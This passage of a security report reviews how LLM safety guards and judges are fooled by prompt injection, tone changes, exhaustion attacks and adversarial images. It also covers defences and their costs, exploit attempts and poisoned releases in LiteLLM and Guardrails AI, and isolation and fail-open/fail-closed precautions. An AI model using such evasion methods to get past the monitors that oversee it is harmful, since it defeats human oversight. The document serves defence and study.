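If "yes" means "unsafe", the guard flags the content when the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Every token in the sequence can shift the score, including those the attacker wrote. The labels that separate the policy from the content are often plain text, and no mechanism like a parameterised query enforces the boundary.

Developers have known about this weakness since at least 2023, when the paper that introduced Meta's Llama Guard warned that the model "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" (quoted in Kanwat, 2026, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard keeps the policy in the system message, which it is trained to prioritize, but Kanwat's attacks still worked on it. Adding a policy line against following instructions in the content made no difference on Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral AI.

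### Wrong verdicts

Kanwat tested five guards that anyone can download, using up to 600 harmful texts per guard from public benchmarks. Only texts that the guard flagged without an attack counted, so every success was an error caused by the attack. For each guard, the strongest of 52 kinds of attack got between 93% and 100% of these texts past the guard.

Those figures make the attacker look more successful, because Kanwat picked the strongest attack after seeing the results. An attack chosen before the final tests succeeded on 72% to 100% of the harmful texts that the filters had originally flagged. Shieldstral had flagged only 50% of the harmful texts before the attack, so a 72% success rate cut its detection rate to about 14%. Google's ShieldGemma had flagged just 28%, so the 100% success rate against it applies only to those texts.

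Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a milder test on eight safety judges, one of them a simple keyword filter. They changed the tone of the text around 600 model replies but not the replies themselves. They also measured how often each judge gave different verdicts on identical input, because verdict changes below that rate could be noise.

Changes of tone had little effect on most judges. GPT-4o-mini did worst, changing 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", against a noise rate of 0.5%. Llama Guard 4 changed up to 12.3%, and nearly all of those errors recurred on three repeats, so asking it again would not have helped. No change of tone altered more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which was below its noise rate. Yet Kanwat's attacks got the same model to clear at least 72% of the texts it had flagged, so a guard that resists one kind of attack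 may have no resistance to another.

Guards also differ widely on ordinary jailbreaks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten downloadable guards on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on the 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects the guard had learned the style of the public prompts or had seen them in training.

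Young reports that every guard scored lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, but the two sets are not equally difficult. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. If it passed all ten harmless new prompts, Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so most of its apparent drop came from the mix of prompts. By the same calculation, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard caught fell from about 91% to 29%, so it did fail to generalise.

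### Slow verdicts

Some guards write out an analysis before giving a verdict. Each extra token takes time and costs money, and an agent normally waits for the verdict before it acts. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether text in a web page or file could prolong the analysis. Across eight models, hostile text made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text did. Six earlier methods, tested on one of the models, made it at most 1.2 times as long.

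The team then put hostile text on the pages of a test shop and gave a web agent ten tasks. The average check went from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds, and the guard's token use rose from 793 to 31,203 per task, about 39 times as much. The longest delay was in a different system, where NeMo Guardrails used a reasoning model to check messages between agents. One check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times the normal delay, although the average increase for hostile text in tool results was about tenfold. Other agents that shared the guard waited about two minutes.

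A time limit on the filter's checks caps the delay, but the filter must then either allow an action when its check times out (failing open) or block it (failing closed). With a 30-second limit that failed open, the shopping agent submitted a payment after ten of its 11 checks had timed out. When the limit failed closed, the filter blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The agent completed six of ten tasks when the filter failed open and three when it failed closed, compared with five on the clean site, but ten tasks are too few to give much weight to these differences.

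The attack depends on the guard writing at length. ShieldAgent, a model trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict, resisted hostile text on its own. To slow it 14-fold, the team had to force it to keep generating past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who only supplies a document cannot do. The paper also argues that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the hostile text more faithfully. Its web test gives little support for this, since the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini about 28-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only about sevenfold.

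### False alarms

An attacker can also make a guard block harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to everyday photographs and tested them on four guards that read images and text together. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures publicly without knowing what users will type with them. Ordinary users upload the pictures to a service, which rejects their requests.

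When the attacker didn't know users' prompts, Llama Guard 3 Vision rejected 78% to 84% of the altered images, depending on the image collection and the size of the changes. Across all four guards, the range was 70% to 86%. The guards rejected at most 0.4% of the original images, partly because the researchers replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm on an original image.

The attacker needed the guard's weights, which are public for all four models. Pictures made to fool one guard fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, so a company with a private guard is much less exposed to this method. Smoothing the images, the best of three simple image-processing treatments, lowered the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 61.4%.

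### Defences and their costs

Kanwat retrained Shieldstral to resist the attacks. Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt that told it to ignore tone and judge only the content. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied judges that grade the quality of answers and replaced a single judge with a committee that decides by majority vote.

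| Defence | Attack success before | After | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard (Kanwat) | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% | Slightly less accurate on ordinary text |
| New grading prompt (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) | 19.9% | 1.7% | Small changes in false alarms, in both directions |
| Three filters combined (Maloyan) | 73.8% | 42.1% | Cheaper than a committee |
| Committee of seven models (Maloyan) | 73.8% | 19.3% | About seven times the computation |

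Kanwat measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a guard scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.80. The same training did more harm to Llama Guard 3, whose false alarms on harmless text that resembled an attack rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. The training also failed against a persistent attacker. A search with access to the retrained guard's score and up to 300 tries per text got past the guard on 47 of 50 texts.

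Maloyan's committee adds little delay if its members run at the same time: 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a loss of usefulness of 0.02. Voting alone does not explain its success. If a text misleads each of seven judges independently with probability *p*, the chance that it misleads at least four is

P(majority misled) = Σ (from *k* = 4 to 7) C(7, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(7−*k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from seven. The attack misled Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge, 73.8% of the time. Seven independent judges that weak would do worse together than one alone, with a 92% chance of a wrong majority. Even seven as strong as Claude 3 Opus, the best judge tested, would be misled 35% of the time. The measured 19.3% is lower still, probably because text tuned to fool one model often fails on others, which is Maloyan's own hypothesis. An attacker who could test texts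 against the whole committee might therefore do considerably better.

Other defences explicitly trade missed attacks against false alarms. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), the operator sets a maximum rate of missed attacks, and software searches for a grading prompt that stays within that limit while passing as much harmless traffic as possible. The chosen prompts stayed within the limit on new test data, but the guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that most of the jailbreak defences it tested made models less accurate on legitimate tasks, particularly in health and law.

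A defence can be too slow to use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter with a limit of 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet it consistently, and one candidate that ran locally took 150 milliseconds. A guard held to that limit has little time for long reasoning, which limits its exposure to the exhaustion attack.

### How the harm compares with code injection

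Code injection in LiteLLM's guardrails could expose the provider keys and let an attacker alter later answers. Misleading a guard model makes it return a wrong verdict, while stalling it prevents any verdict, much as the pattern flaw in guardrails-detectors does. Neither failure by itself exposes a key or a file.

A guard's wrong verdict can do serious damage if it approves a dangerous action, such as an agent's command to delete a company's files. The damage depends on what the agent can access, so an operator can limit it by restricting the agent, even if the guard still makes mistakes.

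A guard becomes more dangerous when it has tools. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested, the same model chooses each action and rates its risk. Hostile text in a project file can therefore affect both the command and the check on it. Running code that the guard writes adds another risk. GuardAgent, a research system, has a language model write safety checks as executable code. Text that steers the model could lead to code injection unless a sandbox contains the code, although the GuardAgent paper does not demonstrate such an attack.

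Young found a less severe way for a guard's output to cause harm. Two guards answered harmful requests instead of classifying them in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses. Young calls this a path to harmful content, but the user sees that content only if the application displays the guard's raw output. An application that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" would discard the answer and have to fail open or closed.

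Attackers can reach guard models more easily than most of the code flaws described earlier, because these models process every message by design. Guard models are also harder to repair, as Kanwat's retraining showed.

### From laboratory rates to deployed systems

Kanwat counted an attack as successful when the guard cleared the text, and did not test whether another model then complied. In a real service, the main model might refuse, or a second filter might catch its answer. The 93% success rate in these experiments is therefore an upper limit on how often the tested texts would cause harm, and Kanwat presents it that way.

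The attacker's assumed access matters just as much. Shi and colleagues needed a guard's weights, and Kanwat's search against the retrained guard needed its exact score. An operator can hide the score and limit repeated attempts, but anyone can download an open guard and practise on it privately. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks through a judge's system prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average than attacks through the submitted text, which is normally all that outsiders control. Kanwat's basic attack is more worrying for operators because it required neither weights nor scores.

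Laboratory tests can also understate how often attacks succeed. Kanwat's retrained guard stopped almost every attack on a fixed list but rarely withstood the search that adapted to it. A low success rate against a fixed list is therefore poor evidence that a guard is secure. Laboratory rates may be out of date too, because Maloyan tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and companies have since released much stronger models.

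Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, so some published success rates depend on the same kind of model that the attacks mislead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that such judges do not measure robustness reliably. When Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested eight judges, all eight agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered replies, though one of them, a crude keyword filter, accounts for some of the disagreement.

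Real traffic also contains far fewer attacks than a typical test set. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs in which roughly 1% contained hidden instructions for a model, whether or not those instructions worked. At that rate, 1,000 CVs would include about 10 attacks. A guard that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 5% of the 990 honest CVs would flag about 50 honest applicants, or five for every attacker.

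## Attack attempts, exposed servers and poisoned releases

On 15 April 2026, a week after X41 D-Sec published a way to escape LiteLLM's guardrail sandbox, strangers began sending code to decoy servers that imitated the gateway's guardrail tester. Zenity, an AI security company, ran the decoys and logged the requests. Its log is the best public evidence that attackers have tried to exploit a guardrail's own code, but it records no victims. Poisoned releases, in which attackers published malware as a new version of LiteLLM, did clearer harm to its users in 2026.

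### Attempts on the guardrail tester

A honeypot is a decoy system put online to attract and record attacks. It has no legitimate users, so almost every request to it is a scan, a mistake or an attack. It also holds no real secrets, so someone who breaks in harms nobody while revealing what they would do to a real server.

Zenity's honeypots received 569 requests to the guardrail tester between 15 April and 24 May. On the first day, 520 of them carried the same harmless function, which only returned a fixed marker. A sender who got the marker back knew that the key was valid and that the server ran submitted code. Zenity classes all 569 requests as attempts to exploit CVE-2026-40217, the sandbox flaw. That label is too strong for the 520 probes, because they did not try to leave the sandbox, and a repaired gateway would presumably have returned the same marker. At most 49 requests were escape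 attempts, and Zenity does not give the exact number.

Most of the requests (505) included a guessed master key, and the other 64 left the key blank. The senders tried 47 different keys, all defaults or obvious phrases connected with LiteLLM. They were evidently looking for gateways whose operators had never set their own key.

The hand-written attacks came in May, from other addresses. Some tried to read the gateway's environment variables, where LiteLLM keeps its provider keys, and others tried to run commands on the server. The old sandbox's word search would have blocked the crudest. Zenity replayed two of the more careful ones in its lab against version 1.83.0, which has the flaw. One returned a secret Zenity had planted, and the other ran its command, so at least some of the senders had working exploits. The replay does not show how often the guessed keys would have worked on real servers,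 because Zenity had set the key on its own test gateway.

The first probes arrived on the day BerriAI merged its fix, at least a week before operators could install a stable release that included it.

All 569 requests came from eight addresses, and Zenity attributes the probing to two of them. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers. Six of the eight addresses also appeared in Zenity's records of attacks on other parts of LiteLLM, in several cases on the same day. The guardrail tester was probably one of several ways into LiteLLM that these senders tried, and they may have had no particular interest in guardrails. Honeypots on the open internet also miss attackers who steal an administrator's key and use it inside a company's network.

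### Servers that accepted the example key

Guessing default keys can work because some operators don't replace them. Shriki describes a Wiz scan of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways, which The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) dates to February 2026. The scan found 294 open gateways, or 9.6%. Of these, 191 had no master key and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still had the example key from LiteLLM's setup guide.

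Setting a master key on a gateway that lacks one also switches on authentication. From version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key no longer treats every caller as an administrator. Upgrading does not help a gateway that uses the example key, so its operator has to choose a new key.

On any of these servers, the guardrail flaws lose their main precondition, because a stranger already has an administrator's access. The effect on severity is large. Red Hat's score of 7.2 for the production-route flaw, CVE-2026-59821, assumes that the attacker needs high privileges. With that field set to "none", the same formula gives

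exploitability = 4.57 × 0.85 = 3.88,

and the score rises to 9.8.

LiteLLM's maintainers would reject this calculation. According to The Hacker News, their security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving out the master key. That is a reasonable way to define a software bug, but operators need to know the danger to their own servers. The maintainers also share some responsibility for the mistake, because in September the setup guide still contained the example key, with a comment telling operators to replace it before any real use.

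Neither account gives the number of the 294 servers that ran a version with a guardrail flaw, so it is unclear how many could have been taken over through a guardrail. Some of the 294 may also have been honeypots, since a decoy that accepts a default key attracts more attackers. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were honeypots or test systems, so there is no reliable current figure.

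Repairing the guardrail would not have protected these servers, because the flaw was one of several routes from the master key to the wider system. The Hacker News reports that anyone with the key can read the provider keys stored on the gateway. Wiz also showed that an administrator can make the gateway forward requests to internal addresses and obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it runs on. LiteLLM treats this as a feature for trusted administrators and has not changed it. Nobody has reported such an attack on a real deployment, but the demonstration weakens Zenity's argument that a master key gives access only to the gateway.

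A strong master key did not fully restore the precondition either, because Obsidian's two permission flaws let ordinary users gain an administrator's powers. In October the security company Check Point described further ways for any account holder to take over an old gateway. Palmer (2026) reports in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that one of them, CVE-2026-59823, is a server-side request forgery flaw that could expose provider keys. Check Point gave 1.83.9 as a safe version for its findings, but an operator who upgraded only that far would not have had the new guardrail sandbox, which came in the next release.

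### Exploited flaws in the gateway

CVE-2026-59822 is a flaw in how LiteLLM checks logins for MCP connections to outside tools. On these connections, the gateway accepts both its own keys and tokens that it passes on to outside services such as GitHub. When a credential failed LiteLLM's check, the gateway treated it as a token for an outside service and let the caller in with an empty identity. Readers can easily mistake this for a guardrail flaw because its CVE number is one digit away from that of the production-route flaw, and the same Wiz report describes both.

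A stranger could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all users. Depending on the tool, they might query a database or read a private code repository. The security company Corgea lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected.

Wiz saw attackers exploit the LiteLLM flaw on its honeypots, and on 2 September CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. US federal civilian agencies must repair every flaw in the catalogue by a deadline. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers this flaw and six other additions, including flaws in the software packages Kestra and Starlette.

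Two other LiteLLM flaws had entered the catalogue earlier in the year. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, describes an SQL injection in the code that checks gateway keys, which attackers exploited within days of its disclosure. The program had made the classic mistake of not using a parameterised query to pass the caller's key to the database. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes a command injection in the gateway.

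| Flaw | Part of LiteLLM | Type | In CISA's catalogue | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Check of gateway keys | SQL injection | Added May 2026 | Exploitation within days of disclosure |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Gateway | Command injection | Added June 2026 | Exploitation, according to CISA |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Login for MCP connections | Failed authentication | Added 2 September 2026 | Exploitation on Wiz's honeypots |
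| CVE-2026-40217 | Guardrail test route | Sandbox escape | Not listed on 11 April 2026 | Attempts on Zenity's honeypots |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Guardrail production route | Code injection | No listing reported | None reported |

A flaw can be listed in the catalogue even if it has had no victims. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Failed attempts and code that runs successfully on a honeypot count as exploitation, but scanning, security research and published demonstrations do not. SecurityWeek describes the same rule.

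Under these rules, Zenity's 520 probes look more like scanning, but the attacks in May would probably qualify CVE-2026-40217 for the catalogue. CraftedSignal's *LiteLLM Remote Code Execution via Bytecode Rewriting (CVE-2026-40217)* (2026), an automated summary, marks the flaw as not in the catalogue, but the summary dates from four days before the first probe, and there appears to be no report of a later listing. The official evidence of exploitation is therefore stronger for the gateway than for its guardrail, although the public evidence for CVE-2026-59822 also comes from honeypots.

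### The search for a victim

Nobody appears to have publicly identified an organisation that attackers breached through an injection flaw in a guardrail. That includes the flaws in LiteLLM's two guardrail routes, Guardrails AI and Red Hat's detectors.

Part of the explanation may be that such attacks are rare. An attacker with LiteLLM's master key can steal provider keys without attacking the guardrail, and most of the other flaws require a victim to load a file or an attacker to reach an internal service. Zenity and Wiz also sell security products, so they would have had good reason to publicise a victim if they had found one.

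The lack of a known victim is good evidence against widespread, noisy attacks but weak evidence against a few careful ones, because a victim could easily go unnoticed. Code that escapes the sandbox in LiteLLM's default container could alter any logs stored there. The theft of a provider key may be discovered only weeks later, through an unexpected bill, with no sign of how the key was stolen. Companies that trace a break-in seldom publish the cause. Barracuda took more than seven months to notice the attacks on its mail gateway, and CVE-2026-40217 became public only in April 2026.

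### A poisoned scanner and LiteLLM's March releases

The best-documented thefts from LiteLLM's users involved two malicious versions of the package. Attackers published them on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, after getting LiteLLM's publishing token, which works like a password, through the open-source security scanner Trivy. The thefts did not depend on a bug in the gateway or its guardrails.

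Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, traced the attack to one of Trivy's automated workflows, which ran outside contributors' code and gave it access to the project's secrets. Attackers used this to take over the project and publish a malicious Trivy release. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each version, always installed the newest Trivy without checking it. When it ran, the malicious release copied out the pipeline's credentials, and the attackers used them to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

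LiteLLM's pipeline ran a scanner for known code weaknesses where it could reach the token for publishing packages, although scanning does not require permission to publish. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of excess privilege in 1975.

Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, but version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware collected cloud credentials, passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then installed a back door and, on Kubernetes clusters, tried to spread to every machine. Integrity checks did not detect the malware because they compare a file with what the publisher uploaded, and the attackers had uploaded it with genuine credentials.

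Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware because a mistake in it made his computer run out of memory while he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. He traced the problem to LiteLLM, which the plugin had installed without his asking. After someone reported the compromise on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 stolen accounts in 102 seconds and used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report.

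LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk says about three hours, from 10:39 to roughly 13:38 UTC. Snyk's figure fits the other events better. If LiteLLM's were right, PyPI would already have blocked the packages when FutureSearch opened its public report at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload.

Operators who reacted correctly to the compromise were still exposed to the guardrail flaw. Snyk advised them to stay on 1.82.6 or an older version, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced 1.83.0 as a clean release on 30 March. None of these versions had the new guardrail sandbox, which LiteLLM added in 1.83.10.

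### The poisoned Guardrails AI package

On the evening of 11 May, US Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version 0.10.1 of the Guardrails AI library. Researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI blocked the package, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*. Version 0.10.2 is clean.

The record is classified as CWE-506, embedded malicious code. This is not an injection flaw, because the attacker's instructions were part of the program itself. Even flawless guardrail code would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker replaced the package that contained it. The record has a CVE number, so a careless count of guardrail flaws could include it.

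Guardrails AI found no requests from the malicious version to its own systems and no evidence that user data had leaked through them. This is weak evidence that users were unaffected, because credential-stealing malware normally sends what it finds to the attacker and has no reason to contact the library's maker. The company advised everyone who had installed 0.10.1 to replace any credentials accessible from the affected machine.

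The other targets suggest that the attackers did not choose Guardrails AI because it is a safety tool, and that it may simply have been within their worm's reach. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) links the package to a worm from TeamPCP, the group that Snyk holds responsible for the March attack on LiteLLM. The worm steals credentials and spreads to every package that it can access. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) shows that the same wave of attacks hit Mistral AI's official programming libraries and TanStack's software for moving between the pages of a web application.

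### LiteLLM's October release

Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again on 21 October, in version 1.107.0. The attack began with the administrative key that LiteLLM staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The key was for an experimental platform for AI agents. Because these agents propose changes to code, the platform had a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code. Wang explains that this token should have allowed access to only a few projects. Instead, it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights.

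The attacker took the token on or after 10 October and used it to collect two engineers' tokens. Releases normally required approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the malicious release and the other's to approve it. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it, but doing so would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

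The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. LiteLLM needed almost another hour to remove the container images, partly because it had to wake the people with access to them. According to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), the malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be much smaller, because one automated system can download a package many times. But there were certainly some victims, because the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Wang also found that the attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

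### The value of a trusted tool

Snyk argues that the attackers behind the March compromise favoured tools with wide access. Their targets included the security scanners Trivy and KICS and the model gateway LiteLLM. The scanners have to read a company's code and configuration, and LiteLLM holds keys for many model providers, so stealing from one of these tools yields more than stealing from an ordinary program. The argument is convincing for these three products, although the worm in May spread to packages with no special access.

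Attackers gain the same from compromising a guardrail inside a gateway whether they use an injection flaw or a poisoned release. The harm from a compromise, which the earlier calculation of a filter's net benefit includes, is therefore similar for both. The chance of compromise is easier to estimate for poisoned releases, because records of when the packages were online are public.

Suppose a company's build system installs the newest LiteLLM from PyPI once a day, at a fixed time that is equally likely to be any time of day. By Snyk's timeline, the March packages were available for 2.98 hours, and the October package was available for 1.72 hours. The chance that the system installed at least one of them is

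1 − (1 − 2.98/24) × (1 − 1.72/24) ≈ 19%.

Using LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes for March lowers the chance to about 10%. A company that installed the newest version only once a month, at random times, would have had a chance of about 0.6% over the year, close to the invented 1% in the earlier example. Few products have two such attacks in a year, so these percentages are much too high for a typical guardrail.

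## Which precautions would have stopped the disclosed flaws

Storing rules as data, matching patterns in guaranteed time, and installing only pinned package versions would each have prevented some of the disclosed flaws. Isolating the filter would have reduced the damage from every disclosed flaw but would not have fully prevented any of them.

### How the precautions work

A rule stored as data consists of values such as a field name, a maximum length and the action to take. A fixed program reads these values and checks each message against them, but never runs any part of the rule as code. For requests that a model sends to other services, NVIDIA similarly recommends inserting parameters into audited templates and letting the user control as few of them as possible.

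Policies too complicated for a list of values can be written in a small language that has no commands for opening files or contacting servers. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate agents' prompts and written policies into one such language, Cedar. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did.

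If a rule has to be ordinary code, the operator can run it in a separate container, so that code escaping a Python sandbox does not end up inside the gateway. NVIDIA documents a separate server for custom code in NeMo Guardrails and advises operators to put it on its own network segment, require authentication between it and the guardrail, and limit its resources.

Three more measures reduce what an attacker can do inside the container. The operator can run the filter without root privileges, which stops the attacker from changing system files, and keep provider keys out of the environment so they can't be stolen. A filter that calls a hosted guard model still needs a key, but the operator can issue a separate one with a spending limit. Finally, the operator can block all outbound connections except to listed addresses, which makes it much harder to send stolen data out.

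Pattern engines differ in how they search. Python's standard engine may try every way of dividing the text, which can take about 2^*n* steps for *n* identical letters. An engine with guaranteed running time, such as Google's RE2, reads the text once and keeps a list of every place in the pattern that the match could have reached. That list cannot outgrow the pattern, so

steps ≤ constant × pattern length × text length.

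For 30 letters and a pattern of ten symbols, the product of the two lengths is 300, while 2^30 is about a billion. The operator still has to cap both lengths, because a huge pattern applied to a huge text would be slow in any engine.

Pinning a package means recording its exact version and hash, so that the build system refuses any other file. A signature shows whose credentials were used to publish a file.

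### The precautions set against the flaws

The table shows what would have happened if each precaution had been applied to the component that had the flaw. "Stops" means the attack would have failed, "limits" means it could have succeeded but done less damage, and a dash means the precaution would have made no difference. These are judgments based on the published causes of the flaws, since nobody appears to have rerun the attacks with each precaution in place.

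| Flaw | Rules as data | Separate container | No root | No provider keys | Restricted network | Guaranteed-time matching | Pinned packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI rule file, CVE-2024-45858 | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Guardrails AI XML leak, CVE-2024-6961 | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Guardrails Hub install script, CVE-2026-31233 | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Limits |
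| Red Hat schema, CVE-2026-15143 and CVE-2026-15378 | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Red Hat pattern, CVE-2026-15154 | – | Limits | – | – | – | Stops | – |
| LiteLLM guardrail code, CVE-2026-40217 and CVE-2026-59821 | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – |
| Templates in LiteLLM's prompt tester and Giskard Checks, CVE-2026-42203 and CVE-2026-40320 | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – |
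| fastapi-guard patterns, CVE-2025-53539 | – | Limits | – | – | – | Stops | – |
| Poisoned LiteLLM releases | – | – | Limits | – | Limits | – | Stops |
| Poisoned Guardrails AI release | – | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | Stops |

Storing rules as data would not have stopped the XML leak or the schema flaw, because those rules were already data. Both formats can contain references to other files, and the software followed those references. NVIDIA recommends hard-coding addresses and paths wherever possible. That would have stopped the schema flaw, because the detector would have loaded only the schemas its developers had chosen.

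Restricting network access would have blocked the schema detector's requests to other machines, but the detector could still have opened local files. A container doesn't solve that problem, because Red Hat's detectors already ran in one and the files inside included the service's access token.

The Hub's installer could have treated the manifest as data and ignored the script it named, but a malicious validator would still have run on first use. Pinning would have protected developers who already had a safe version of the validator, but not those who chose a malicious package.

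LiteLLM could not have stored the rules for its custom guardrails as data without giving up the feature. A company that needs custom code has to rely on isolation, and the four isolation measures work best together. For example, a separate container that still held the provider keys and had open network access would have given an attacker much of the same access as the gateway.

The table does not cover who may submit code. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, only people who can run any command on the service that hosts the interpreter should be able to make a model run Python. The same rule would suit LiteLLM's guardrail editor.

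Signatures would probably not have stopped the malicious March releases of LiteLLM, because the attackers published them with genuine credentials. Pinning the package version would have stopped a build system from installing them automatically, but an operator has to upgrade eventually. Waiting a day before each upgrade would have avoided all three attacks on LiteLLM and Guardrails AI, since each poisoned package was on PyPI for about three hours or less. LiteLLM could also have pinned Trivy, the scanner through which attackers stole its publishing token in March.

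### Failing open and failing closed

An attacker who can stall a filter forces its operator to choose between failing open, which lets requests through unchecked, and failing closed, which cuts off every user for as long as the attack lasts. An operator who plans only for accidents can underestimate the risk of failing open, because an attacker who causes an outage also chooses when it happens, and the filter catches nothing during that time. If outages were random, a filter that catches 80% of attacks and is unavailable 0.1% of the time would still catch 0.8 × 0.999 = 79.9% of attacks if it failed open. Failing closed would take the application down for almost nine hours a year.

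Some products fail open in ways that an operator could miss. As of November 2025, if Microsoft's content filter for OpenAI models on Azure was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered, and the application could tell only from an error message in the response. Fiddler sells a guardrail service that works with the LiteLLM gateway. By default, the gateway blocks requests if it cannot reach the service but lets them through if a check inside the service times out. An operator who tested these defaults by disconnecting the service would see requests blocked, but text that stalls a detector would still get through.

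NeMo Guardrails has no single policy for handling failures, according to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*. How it responds depends on the engine, the check and the outside provider, and developers of custom code have to define the response themselves. NVIDIA advises operators to test timeouts, provider errors, malformed results and missing dependencies separately.

Failing open is defensible when a missed violation would do little harm or when another control would contain it. A filter for rude language in a drafting tool can fail open, because people read the draft before sending it. Failing closed is better before an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or the release of personal data. In the earlier experiment, for example, the shopping agent submitted a payment after most of its checks had timed out.

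One application can fail open for some actions and closed for others. An agent could keep reading order records while its filter is down but wait before paying anyone. An operator can also refuse only the request whose check timed out, so that an attacker's slow message blocks only the attacker. This works if the system can kill a stalled check and each user can occupy only a few workers at once. Guaranteed-time matching and separate processes therefore make failing closed much less disruptive.

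Missing data calls for the same decision as a missing verdict. Suppose a rule allows refunds unless an account is frozen. If the account's status is missing, carelessly written code may treat the account as not frozen and approve the refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents' tool calls that avoids this. The guardrail treats missing or malformed data as an error, not as a "no", and allows a call only if every relevant rule runs without error.

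### What the precautions cost

Every check adds delay, and NVIDIA gives no general figure because the delay depends on the configuration. Operators can hide some of the delay by checking the prompt while the model writes its answer, then discarding the answer if the check fails. They still pay for the discarded answer, as LiteLLM warns in its instructions for the Cygnal filter. Some checks also cannot run in parallel. For instance, a detector that masks personal data has to finish before any detector that should receive only the masked text.

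Rules also become less flexible. RE2 does not support some features of ordinary regular expressions, such as matching a repeat of earlier text, so developers may have to rewrite their patterns. Many company rules need only a pattern or a schema, but code is harder to replace when a rule depends on earlier requests or on another system's records.

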